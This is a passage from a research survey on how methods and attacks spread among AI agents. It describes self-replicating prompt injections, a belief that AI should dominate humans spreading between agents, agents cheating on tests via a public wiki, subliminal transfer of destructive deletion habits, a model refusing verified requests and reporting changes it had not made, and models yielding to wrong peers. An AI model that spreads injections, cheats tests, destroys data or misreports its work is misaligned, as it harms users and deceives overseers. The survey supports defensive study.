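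The weakness exists because a bad rating lowers the harness's estimate of the advisor but does not block the action. An agent could fix this by refusing any action it rates as clearly harmful, however high its estimate of the source.

The harness also depends on accurate ratings. Robinson and colleagues tried it on ten Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The models rated bad moves less negatively there than in the other settings, and the plain warning worked better than the harness.

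Accurate ratings may be even harder for an agent considering a peer's method, because the agent is looking for something it does not already know. If the database agent cannot see why a new way of copying records is faster, it may rate a real improvement near zero and keep its slow method. A single rating for a whole file can also hide one harmful step among eleven good ones. The agent should therefore rate each step separately. If it cannot judge a step, it should run that step on a copy of the database with invented records and no network access.

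## How do harmful methods spread from agent to agent?

An agent that adopts a harmful method by mistake can spread it to others. If the database agent runs the peer's migration, finds it fast and publishes a tidied version, other companies' agents will see one more recommendation for it when they decide whether to use it. How far the method spreads depends on how many agents each adopter exposes to it, what share of them adopt it, and what share of those pass it on.

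### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose each agent that passes the method on exposes 10 others, 30% of them adopt it, and half of those pass it on in turn. Each case, meaning an agent that passes the method on, then leads to

10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5

new cases on average. Since this is more than 1, spread grows. The tenth round alone brings about 58 new cases.

If only 15% of exposed agents adopt the method, each case leads to 0.75 new ones and every round is smaller than the last. One case then leads to

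1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

cases in all, counting the first. About three more agents adopt the method without passing it on.

Agents therefore don't have to refuse every bad method to stop it from spreading. Starting from 1.5, cutting any one of the three numbers by more than a third is enough. It also helps if an agent that adopts a method checks the results before publishing it. Even at 1.5, a method that starts with one case dies out by chance about 37% of the time, if agents decide independently.

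### When every agent runs the same model

Agents that run the same model with similar instructions tend to accept or refuse a method together, so their average acceptance rate greatly understates the risk that many of them will adopt a harmful method at once.

Suppose all the agents run the same model, and a malicious method has a 15% chance of fooling it. Then 85% of such methods fool nobody, and the other 15% fool every agent they reach. When a method succeeds, each case leads to 10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5 more, and the fourth round alone brings 625. Each case still leads to 0.75 more on average across all such methods, but the estimate of about four total cases based on that average is far too low for a method that succeeds. An attacker can also keep trying new versions. If each has its own 15% chance, there is about a 68% chance that at least one of seven will work.

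In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a coding project while one of them tried to convert the rest to a belief. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment tested beliefs rather than methods, but an operator that runs one model everywhere would face the same risk with harmful methods, because its agents would all be susceptible or all be resistant.

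### Text written to spread itself

Most methods spread only if an adopter decides to share them. A self-passing prompt injection is text written so that the agent that reads it also passes it on. If every adopter passes it on, instead of half of them, the number of new cases per case rises from 0.75 back to 1.5.

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of attack in 2024. One study, Morris II, used simulated email assistants and 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an updated version of the study followed the attack text through 20 successive transfers. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. This showed that the attack was feasible, but nobody had observed one spreading through public email.

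*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The harmful text started with one compromised agent and reached all 10 agents in the smallest town in about 5 turns and all 50 in the largest in about 11. It spread quickly at first, then slowed as compromised agents increasingly met others that were already compromised. In runs where agents were less likely to recall the text later, it quickly died out.

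Lee and Tiwari also compared GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o was better at ignoring attacks, but attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed more often overall, partly because the weaker model garbled the text or made other mistakes. A more capable model may therefore ignore more attacks but spread the remaining ones more effectively.

Later tests used more realistic systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports an attack that spread itself between agents on OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system had found self-replicating prompt injections in simulated environments, where agents copied the injections into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models against the behavior (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

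Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread between agents less readily than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible than agents busy with a task. When the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent, far fewer agents adopted the idea. Agents with a short warning in their instructions almost never adopted it. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

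They also followed ideas along chains of up to ten agents that met briefly and kept only their files. Some ideas kept spreading but changed along the way, because each agent retold them in its own words and often made them more acceptable to the next agent. A method that spreads this way could lose a harmful step or a warning that made it safe.

The large malicious campaigns on skill marketplaces in 2026 did not depend on spread from agent to agent. In ClawHavoc, for example, twelve publisher accounts uploaded the skills themselves.

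### How sensible agents settle on a bad method

A bad method can also spread among honest agents that reason well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who face the same choice one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Suppose a line of agents must choose between two migration methods that seem equally promising. Each agent privately runs a test that picks the better method 70% of the time. The first agent follows its test. If the second agent's test agrees with the first agent's choice, the second agent makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied and the second agent tosses a coin.

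If the first two agents choose the same method, the third should choose it too, even if its own test favors the other one. The first choice multiplies the odds in favor of that method by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The second multiplies them by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, because it might have come from a coin toss. Together they give odds of about 3 to 1, which outweigh a single contrary test. This starts an informational cascade, in which the fourth agent can't learn anything about the third's test from its choice and so is in the same position as the third, as is every later agent.

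The first two agents both choose the better method with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both choose the worse one with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. The group therefore settles on the worse method with probability

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25

The cascade's error rate is hardly better than the 30% error rate of one agent working alone. If eleven agents each voted according to their own test, they would choose the worse method only about 8% of the time. Agents can reduce the cascade's error rate to about 16% by following their own test in a tie instead of tossing a coin.

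Forty adopters in a cascade therefore provide no more evidence than the two that started it. An observer who knows only their choices should be about 75% sure that they chose the better method, but the database agent needs to be 90% sure. Forty adopters can provide this little evidence even if all of them tested the method, because the last thirty-eight would have adopted it whatever their tests showed.

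Cascades are also fragile. If one agent publishes a contrary test result, the odds in favor of the method fall from about 3:1 to 1.3:1, and the next agent whose own test also goes against it will switch. An agent with a test that is right 90% of the time can ignore the cascade. Publishing test results, including bad ones, is therefore more useful to later adopters than publishing a list of who uses the method.

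### What agents copied on a public wiki

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a small German wiki to share questions, answers and tips for cheating on the tests, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. The wiki's complete public record contains 14,591 saved versions of 4,579 pages and shows what each agent wrote and what it could have seen beforehand.

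De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used this record to study how each arriving agent chose which page to write on, what to call itself and how to word its message. They focused on the 1,201 usernames under which agents wrote on pages about the tests. A typical username was active for two hours, and the agents remembered nothing afterwards, so anything one group passed to the next had to go through the pages.

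For all three choices, an agent's probability of picking an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see. If a page took up a fifth of the list of recent edits, about a fifth of the agents picking an existing page chose it. If two in ten recent usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too.

A page's visibility affected whether agents chose it more than its past popularity did. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, one that filled ten lines of the recent list was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one that filled a single line. Among equally visible pages, having a few earlier writers roughly doubled a page's chances, but having fifty added nothing further. Agents were also more influenced by the page they were writing on than by recent activity elsewhere. In the 348 cases where the page's usual wording differed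 from the most common recent wording, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

For wording, De Marzo and colleagues express the rule as

P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ

where ρ is the share of form A among the examples in view. The term μA is the chance that an agent writes A even if it sees only the alternative, B, and μB is the reverse. Both represent the agent's own habits. Agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. For terms coined on the wiki, μA and μB added up to only 0.09 on average, compared with 0.28 for habits such as capitalization.

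A planted form fades more slowly if it is a coined term than if it is an ordinary habit. Suppose each new group of agents sees only what the previous group wrote, and someone plants a form, raising its use above the level that the agents' habits would eventually bring it back to. The excess shrinks by 28% per group for an ordinary habit and by 9% for a coined term. After ten groups, about 4% of the excess remains for the ordinary habit and 39% for the coined term.

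Anyone who wrote early, or while the wiki was quiet, could therefore influence later agents without access to their models or instructions. De Marzo and colleagues consider this the most serious result for safety. They include procedures among the kinds of new content that would be easiest to plant.

That last step goes beyond what they measured. Copying a username or an abbreviation is harmless and helps others understand the message, so agents may be more careful about copying a procedure that could fail. The record also shows only what was visible to the agents, which may differ from what they read. Agents that arrived together often had the same task, which could explain some of the similarity but is unlikely to explain their use of terms coined on the wiki.

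Proportional copying also differs from a cascade, in which two matching choices can make everyone after them agree. An option that makes up 60% of the examples in view gets about 60% of the next uses, whether or not it is better. If the database agent found that most notes on such a page recommended skipping the checks for orphaned records, it would learn mainly what earlier visitors had seen there.

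### Warnings on Moltbook

Agents can also slow the spread of a bad method by warning one another. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for such warnings in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

About 18.4% of the posts contained language likely to prompt action, such as "run", "should" or "how to". These posts drew a higher proportion of comments warning against risky or unsafe behavior than other posts did, and slightly less endorsement. Insults were rare on both kinds of post. The agents thus treated instructions with some caution, at least in what they wrote.

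The study cannot show whether the warnings reduced adoption, because nobody knows which instructions agents carried out. There were also far fewer comments than posts, so at least 85% of the posts had no comment in the data. Manik and Wang's method was also crude. They counted any post containing a word from their list, which would include harmless advice, and they identified warnings by keywords too. A comment can protect only agents that read it before they act, whereas the warning that worked well in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues was already in the agents' instructions.

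### Traits that pass through training unseen

An agent can inspect a method it reads. Subliminal learning is harder to guard against, because a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait even though the trait is not visible in those outputs.

In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues had a "teacher" model that favored a particular animal generate sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's. One explanation is that training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's internal settings toward the teacher's. If the two began as the same model, this can also transfer behavior unrelated to the numbers.

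Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its settings. The effect was strongest when the add-on was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. A student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in no more than 20% when they differed, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

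Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found the effect after training all of a small model, Pythia-160M. The effect therefore doesn't always require LoRA, though it may still be fragile in larger models. They also found transfer between models that differed in starting settings, training data, size or design, which earlier work had suggested might be impossible.

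However, preferences transferred through numbers much more strongly when teacher and student began as the same Pythia model. In that case, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting settings and saw their training data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point. But sharing a model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text instead of from finished text.

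Tang and colleagues also tested how the teacher's numbers passed on the preference. They replaced them with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each one. In Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so much of the signal was in frequencies that no reader would notice in a single example. In OLMo models, it kept only 5% to 36%.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found that a dangerous working habit can transfer in the same way as a harmless preference for an animal. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 tasks that did not call for deletion. They discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "purge" and trained students on the rest. The students then handled ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file,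 where they could delete something or take a milder step.

Training on another agent's plans can itself make a student act more hastily, so Dang and colleagues included two comparison groups. One group learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks as the deleting teacher, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

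| What the student learned from | Destructive first choice in a written plan | Destructive first choice when it could investigate | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

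The last two columns come from a simulated environment where the agents could look up information before acting and their actions took effect. There, the comparison groups made destructive first choices at close to the untrained model's rate, but the deleting teacher's students did not. This is good evidence that the students learned the teacher's destructive habit and not just a hastier style.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Three students trained in the same way made a destructive first choice in 9%, 38% and 60% of their written plans. The average effect was smaller when the teacher was based on Llama and the three students were based on Qwen, a different model family. One of those students was less destructive than the untrained model.

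Checking the training data more carefully did not help. A second model read the filtered plans for any hint of deletion and removed one out of 1,200, but the students trained on the remainder were no safer. The first filter may have carried part of the signal by removing far more plans on some topics than on others. The resulting mix of topics could then be harmful even if every remaining plan was harmless.

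Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks. Tests with clear instructions could miss the problem, since the students rarely destroyed anything when told not to. A developer who trained the database agent on the peer's successful migrations should check what the agent does with an old table when nobody has said whether to keep it.

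## How well do present AI agents choose what to copy?

A harmful method spreads only if enough of the agents that see it adopt it. An operator could stop the spread by telling its agents to refuse every method, but they would then gain nothing from their peers. A test of how well agents choose must therefore include both sound and unsound methods, since otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

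### Two acceptance rates and one score

Let H be the share of sound methods that an agent accepts and F the share of unsound ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments, combines them into a discrimination score:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The theory assumes that each method gives the agent some level of confidence, that sound methods give more on average, and that the agent accepts a method when its confidence is above a cutoff. If the confidence levels for sound and unsound methods form bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations. Moving the cutoff changes H and F but not d′. An agent that accepts sound and unsound methods equally often has a d′ of 0.

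The table compares three imaginary agents. The last two columns are for a case where 80% of methods are sound, a sound method gains 1, and an unsound one loses 9 on the live database or 1 on a practice copy.

| Agent | Sound methods accepted | Unsound methods accepted | d′ | Average value per method, live | Average value per method, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.32 | 0.64 |
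| Wary | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Discerning | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The wary agent is the better choice of the two on the live database, but it is worse than the trusting agent at telling sound methods from unsound ones. If the operator raised the trusting agent's cutoff until the agent accepted only 15% of unsound methods, it would still accept 64% of the sound ones, and its average value on the live database would be 0.24.

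The best cutoff depends on the source as well as the stakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies the same theory to people who take advice from AI systems, finds that a neutral cutoff works best when the person and the system are about equally accurate. When the system is more accurate, people do better by accepting more of its advice.

### Correction or manipulation

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used d′ to test seven models. They asked each model every question four times and kept only the questions it answered the same way each time. A simulated user then disagreed without giving any reasoning, pressing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Giving in to a correct user counted toward H, and giving in to a mistaken one counted toward F.

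OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at telling valid corrections from wrong ones, with a d′ (a measure of this ability) between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B accepted at least 96% of corrections whether the user was right or wrong, which is too close to 100% for a reliable d′. Every other model accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, more than either GPT-6 model, so a test that used only valid corrections would have ranked the two best models last.

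Citing a textbook that the models could not consult made five of the seven more willing to give in than plain disagreement did, and it lowered d′ in four. More forceful wording had little additional effect. A skill file that cites benchmark results the database agent cannot look up may affect the agent in the same way.

Basta and colleagues also tried telling three of the models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a verifiable fact supported the change. When the user claimed expertise, this instruction cut how often Llama gave in to a mistaken user from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted a valid correction from 99% to 38%. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.9, still well below that of the GPT-6 models. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction mainly moved the cutoff for changing an answer, which made the model stricter with right and wrong users alike and did not improve its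 d′.

These scores need careful interpretation. H and F come from different questions, and the ones a model got wrong are probably harder, so a low H may reflect difficulty rather than resistance to correction. The cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model could have scored better by recognizing the titles. Deferring to a user is also more reasonable than deferring to a peer, because a user has authority that a peer lacks.

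Whether a model gave in on an answer also did not predict whether it would give in on an action. In a second study, the models played customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models, including Llama, never made the change without verification, and they carried out at least 98% of verified requests. A clear rule with a condition they could check protected models that had given in during arguments. But it did not help Ministral 8B, which refused half of the verified requests and, in a fifth of them, reported a change it had not made.

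In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four small open models with six simulated peers in place of the user. When the peers were split, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. The models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, but corrected only 51.5% of their errors when all six agreed on the right one.

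The models behind these averages had very different cutoffs. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always gave way to unanimous peers, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% of its correct answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones. As in the study of user pressure, the peers gave no reasons, and the two rates come from questions of different difficulty. Still, an operator that measured only resistance to wrong peers would have rated Gemma highly and missed that it rarely corrected its own errors when its peers were right.

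### What the search tool offers

An agent with a large skill library can choose only among the skills that its search tool returns. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools with pairs of skills that do the same kind of job but differ in a detail that matters for the task. For example, a task may require both a map and a set of distances. One skill returns both, while the other calculates the distances but returns only the map.

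Across 1,235 queries, four public search tools put the suitable skill in their top three results 90% to 94% of the time. They also put its unsuitable twin there 34% to 39% of the time. On queries drawn from existing benchmark tasks, the twin appeared in 74% to 88% of cases and ranked first in at least a quarter. Measuring only how often the tools found the suitable skill would miss this problem.

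Some errors arose because ranking software read only the beginning of each skill and missed the passage where the suitable and unsuitable skills differed. When Ding and colleagues gave one ranking model eight times as much text, it ranked the unsuitable skill first in 24% of the benchmark queries instead of 32%. The database agent could face the same problem if two migration skills differ only in a late step that locks the tables.

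These figures do not show which skill an agent would have used. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) is designed to measure this by comparing skills that a person selected with skills that the agent's own software picks from a library.

### Do agents gain from watching their peers?

An agent among peers also has to decide when to look at their work, whom to watch and when to search alone. Jha and colleagues studied these decisions in a setting adapted from the Rendell tournament. Over 100 rounds, ten agents chose among 25 options with different average payoffs. In each round, an agent could see which option one peer had just used and what that peer had earned before choosing its own. Each agent had 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) per round for all its reasoning, and it earned nothing if it used them up before choosing.

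The researchers compared populations that could watch peers with populations of the same model that could not. They compared the two at the same total number of tokens across all agents, so the total included the tokens spent on the search behind any copied discovery.

This differs from dividing reward by tokens. Jha and colleagues give the example of a student who scores 80% after five hours of study and 82% after ten. A second student learns from a friend, stops after five hours and scores 80%. The second student's score per hour is nearly twice as high, even though both students had reached 80% after five hours.

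To check that the peers' choices contained useful information, the researchers first ran a simple algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). For each option, UCB adds a bonus to the estimated payoff, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less often. It then picks the option with the highest total. A social version uses the same rule to decide whether to gather information from a particular peer or rely on its own information. Over 100 rounds, the social version earned 25.7 more per agent than the solo version, where a typical option paid about 1 per round.

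Three language models did not benefit in the same way.

| Model | Change in total reward when it could watch peers | Change in reward per token | Difference in reward per round at equal token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −29.6% | +0.14 ± 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −41.8% | +0.37 ± 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −51.9% | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

In the last two columns, only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that peers helped any of the three models, although the algorithm's results had shown that peers could help.

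The models failed even though they generally copied good options. In 93.2% of comparable cases, the copied option a GPT-OSS agent used was better than the best one it had found alone. But the agents soon settled on the good options they could see and stopped trying others, so the population had fewer discoveries to share, as in Rogers's model. Some agents also spent too long deciding whom to watch. Qwen's agents chose an option in time in 98.1% of rounds when alone, but in only 81.0% when they could watch peers.

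Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. One remedy reserved half of each agent's tokens for the final choice, which raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. The other made agents try something new instead of watching peers in a random 15% of rounds, which widened GPT-OSS's search. Each remedy fixed the problem it targeted, but neither made agents with peers reliably better than solo agents given the same remedy. Forced search helped Ministral's solo agents more than those with peers. Neither remedy improved how the models weighed what they saw against what they had found themselves.

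A narrower search did not always lower rewards. In a version with practically unlimited options, GPT-OSS agents made fewer discoveries when they could watch peers but earned somewhat more on average, though the estimate of that difference is uncertain.

A separate experiment, with fixed skill files for a scheduling task, shows how an unfair comparison can make peers look more valuable than they are. Agents with peers did better at first because only they could get the better files. Once solo agents could get the same files, most of the advantage disappeared.

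### When agents can revise what they copy

Agents can also revise the skill files they copy, which might change the result. Jha and colleagues therefore had populations of five agents write and revise skill files for IFBench, a benchmark in which each answer must meet several conditions that software can check. In each round, an agent could revise a skill using a search program called OpenEvolve, retest a skill, copy the one a peer had just used, or leave its library unchanged. The agents practiced on the same 100 examples for 49 rounds, and the researchers measured their accuracy on 200 others.

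At equal token use, populations with peers scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo populations with the model GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference was statistically significant. GLM's agents with peers averaged 1.3 points higher than its solo agents over the course of learning, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's agents with peers used a third fewer tokens for learning than its solo agents but were no more accurate. Part of that reduction came from the study's design, because an agent that copied a skill skipped the 100-example test that every revision required.

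GLM's agents copied rarely and mostly early, which suggested that early copying might explain their faster start. To test this, the researchers gave each agent exactly four chances to copy, either all in the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. With GLM, agents that spread their copying out finished 2.4 points above those that copied early and 3.0 points above solo agents. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance. About a fifth of the files that GLM's agents copied early were still the file every agent had started with, compared with only 4% when they spread their copying out.

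The agents built on one another's work. By the end, 83% of the skills that GPT-OSS's agents were using, and 57% of GLM's, had been revised, copied by another agent, and then revised again by that agent or a later one. But the skills had few independent origins. Jha and colleagues traced each skill back to the first revision of the shared starting file. When the five GPT-OSS agents worked alone, their skills came from 4.8 separate first revisions on average, but when they had peers, all their skills came from one. For GLM, the number fell from five to 2.3.

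The practice scores also overstated progress. In GPT-OSS's social populations, the share of conditions met rose by 9.0 points on the practice examples but only 2.0 on the held-out ones. The two sets had different token limits, so reuse of the practice examples may explain only part of the gap.

### Choosing whom to rely on

Simple rules could replace the language models in deciding when to copy. When Jha and colleagues let the UCB rule or chance decide, populations used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than solo agents controlled entirely by OpenEvolve, and their final accuracy stayed within about one point of the solo agents'. UCB did not clearly beat random choice. Copying had already spread the same few skills, so peers' scores typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, which left UCB little to choose between.

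In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent received 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, and chose which of two peers should answer each. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent could see how each had done so far. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm kept testing both peers for longer and mostly ended up with the better one.

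Early evidence is a weak basis for such a commitment. If two peers have each answered one question and only one got it right, there is a 40% chance that the successful peer is the worse one. An agent that chose the worse peer can discover and correct its mistake only by going back to the other. In further experiments, Choi and colleagues found that telling agents to balance testing peers against relying on them often worked less well than choosing peers at random. The models in the simple test are old, and newer ones may commit less quickly.

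### Copying without finding the peak

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) compared copying by language models with copying by people. Sixteen agents searched a grid of 10,201 squares for high payoffs over 15 rounds, and each could see the past choices and payoffs of three neighbors. All the language model agents ran GPT-OSS-120B. The study compared them with two algorithms that estimate payoffs across the whole grid and with records of people playing the same game. A choice counted as copying if it was within three squares of a neighbor's previous choice.

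| Agents | Choices counted as copying | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, usual instructions | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model, told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| The two algorithms | 74% and 75% | 0.87 to 0.90 |

The algorithms copied about as often as the default model, but their copying was far more closely linked to success. By the last round, at least one agent had come within a point of the highest possible payoff in 91% to 99% of the algorithms' games, depending on the grid's difficulty. The default model's groups did so in 25% to 54%.

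Part of the problem was that the default agents picked the exact center of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so their neighbors had almost nothing new to show them. Adding a one-sentence instruction to choose the first square at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. Rearranging who could see whom changed it by less than 3 points.

The researchers conclude that the model copied positions without much regard to payoff. That may be right, but the measure cannot distinguish deliberate copying from two agents reaching the same position independently. An algorithm that has found the peak and stays there counts as copying any neighbor that is also there, which would raise its correlation. The study also used one model with one set of instructions, and the people played on different grids.

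### Newer models with a message board

The models in these experiments were mostly small or old. Eichhorn and colleagues tested 13 current ones on their function-guessing task. Three gained substantially from a message board, and the other ten gained little or nothing. An agent that always predicts zero would score 0.5 on this task, and a perfect score is 1. When all five agents had the same functions and eight queries for each, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.63 alone and 0.94 with the board. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.11 and 0.10.

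In one pair of runs that the researchers examined closely, Astra's agents did not compare results until they had used seven of their eight queries. Argon's agents asked one another to wait before using their queries, agreed on what to test and then divided up the work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mostly posted summaries after finishing, and with larger query budgets none of its peers read them.

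These gains qualify but do not contradict the finding that language models do not benefit from peers. Five agents with eight queries each can pool 40 observations of a function, whereas the agents that revised skill files all practiced on the same examples, so copying gave them no new data. Eichhorn and colleagues also limited the number of queries instead of comparing results at equal token use.

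Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that a team of 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 software vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The team seems to have found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of its finds were in parts of the software where the separate agents had not been looking. In the parts that both searched, the two approaches did about equally well. They had only 12 finds in common, so using both was better than using either alone.

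### Agents that act alike

Like the 16 agents that all started in the center of the grid, agents in other experiments also acted alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to make something impressive, and over half built one of the same two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. In a test with a limited job queue, agents flooded the queue with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

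Real-world agents will have more varied instructions and histories, so they should differ more than these agents did. Even so, copies of one model may agree simply because they had the same first idea.

### The lying scout and the lone witness

Anthropic also ran two tests in which one source disagreed with the rest. In the first, a listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful listener could notice that one kept contradicting the others. At higher rates of lying, accuracy on the route decisions fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for the newer Mythos 5.

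The other test was a hidden profile task, in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that favored the right one. That agent had to realize that its information mattered, and the others had to believe it despite the apparent consensus. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These scores do not show whether the groups failed because the agent with the key fact didn't share it or because the others didn't believe it.

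Making agents more or less suspicious cannot fix both failures. Suppose an agent sides with a lone dissenter in a share *a* of cases, whether the dissenter is lying or has the decisive evidence. The agent is then wrong with probability *a* in the first situation and 1 − *a* in the second. If the two situations are equally common, it is wrong half the time whatever the value of *a*. Changing *a* moves the agent's cutoff for trusting a dissenter, but d′, which measures how well it tells the two situations apart, stays at 0.

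To do better, the agent has to consider what the others could have known. The honest scouts had seen some of the same things as the liar, so their reports contradicted the liar's. In the hidden profile task, nobody else had seen the decisive fact, so the others' agreement was not evidence against it.

Suppose the database agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a migration leaves orphaned records. One peer reports that it does, and three others recommend the migration. A peer that checks for orphaned records gets the right answer 90% of the time, so the one report raises the chance of orphaned records to 69%. With the same three-to-one split, the chance stays at 69% if the other three only timed the migration, but falls to about 0.3% if all three checked independently for orphaned records and found none.

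An agent may also misjudge whether its peers agree. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model decide privately whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. The agents then read scripted comments that hinted at a wrong choice without stating any vote. Accuracy fell for all nine models tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 78% to 61%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77% to 29%. When the agents saw one another's original decisions, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 95% of the correct judgments it had dropped, and Llama 3.1 8B recovered 62%.

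Agents therefore benefit from recording their own judgments before discussion and seeing one another's records. But this worked because most of the private judgments were right. In a hidden profile task, most agents would privately favor the wrong option, so showing everyone's first choice would make the wrong consensus look stronger. Those agents would need to share their reasons as well as their choices.

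### What the tests leave out

In most of these tests, copying the wrong thing led to a wrong answer, a lower payoff or some wasted tokens. None made an agent choose between methods when a failure would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good. Chu and Huang's scenarios did describe errors with unequal consequences, but those consequences were hypothetical. The customer-support study suggests that agents may behave differently when they can change something, so their d′ on quiz questions may not carry over to a live database.

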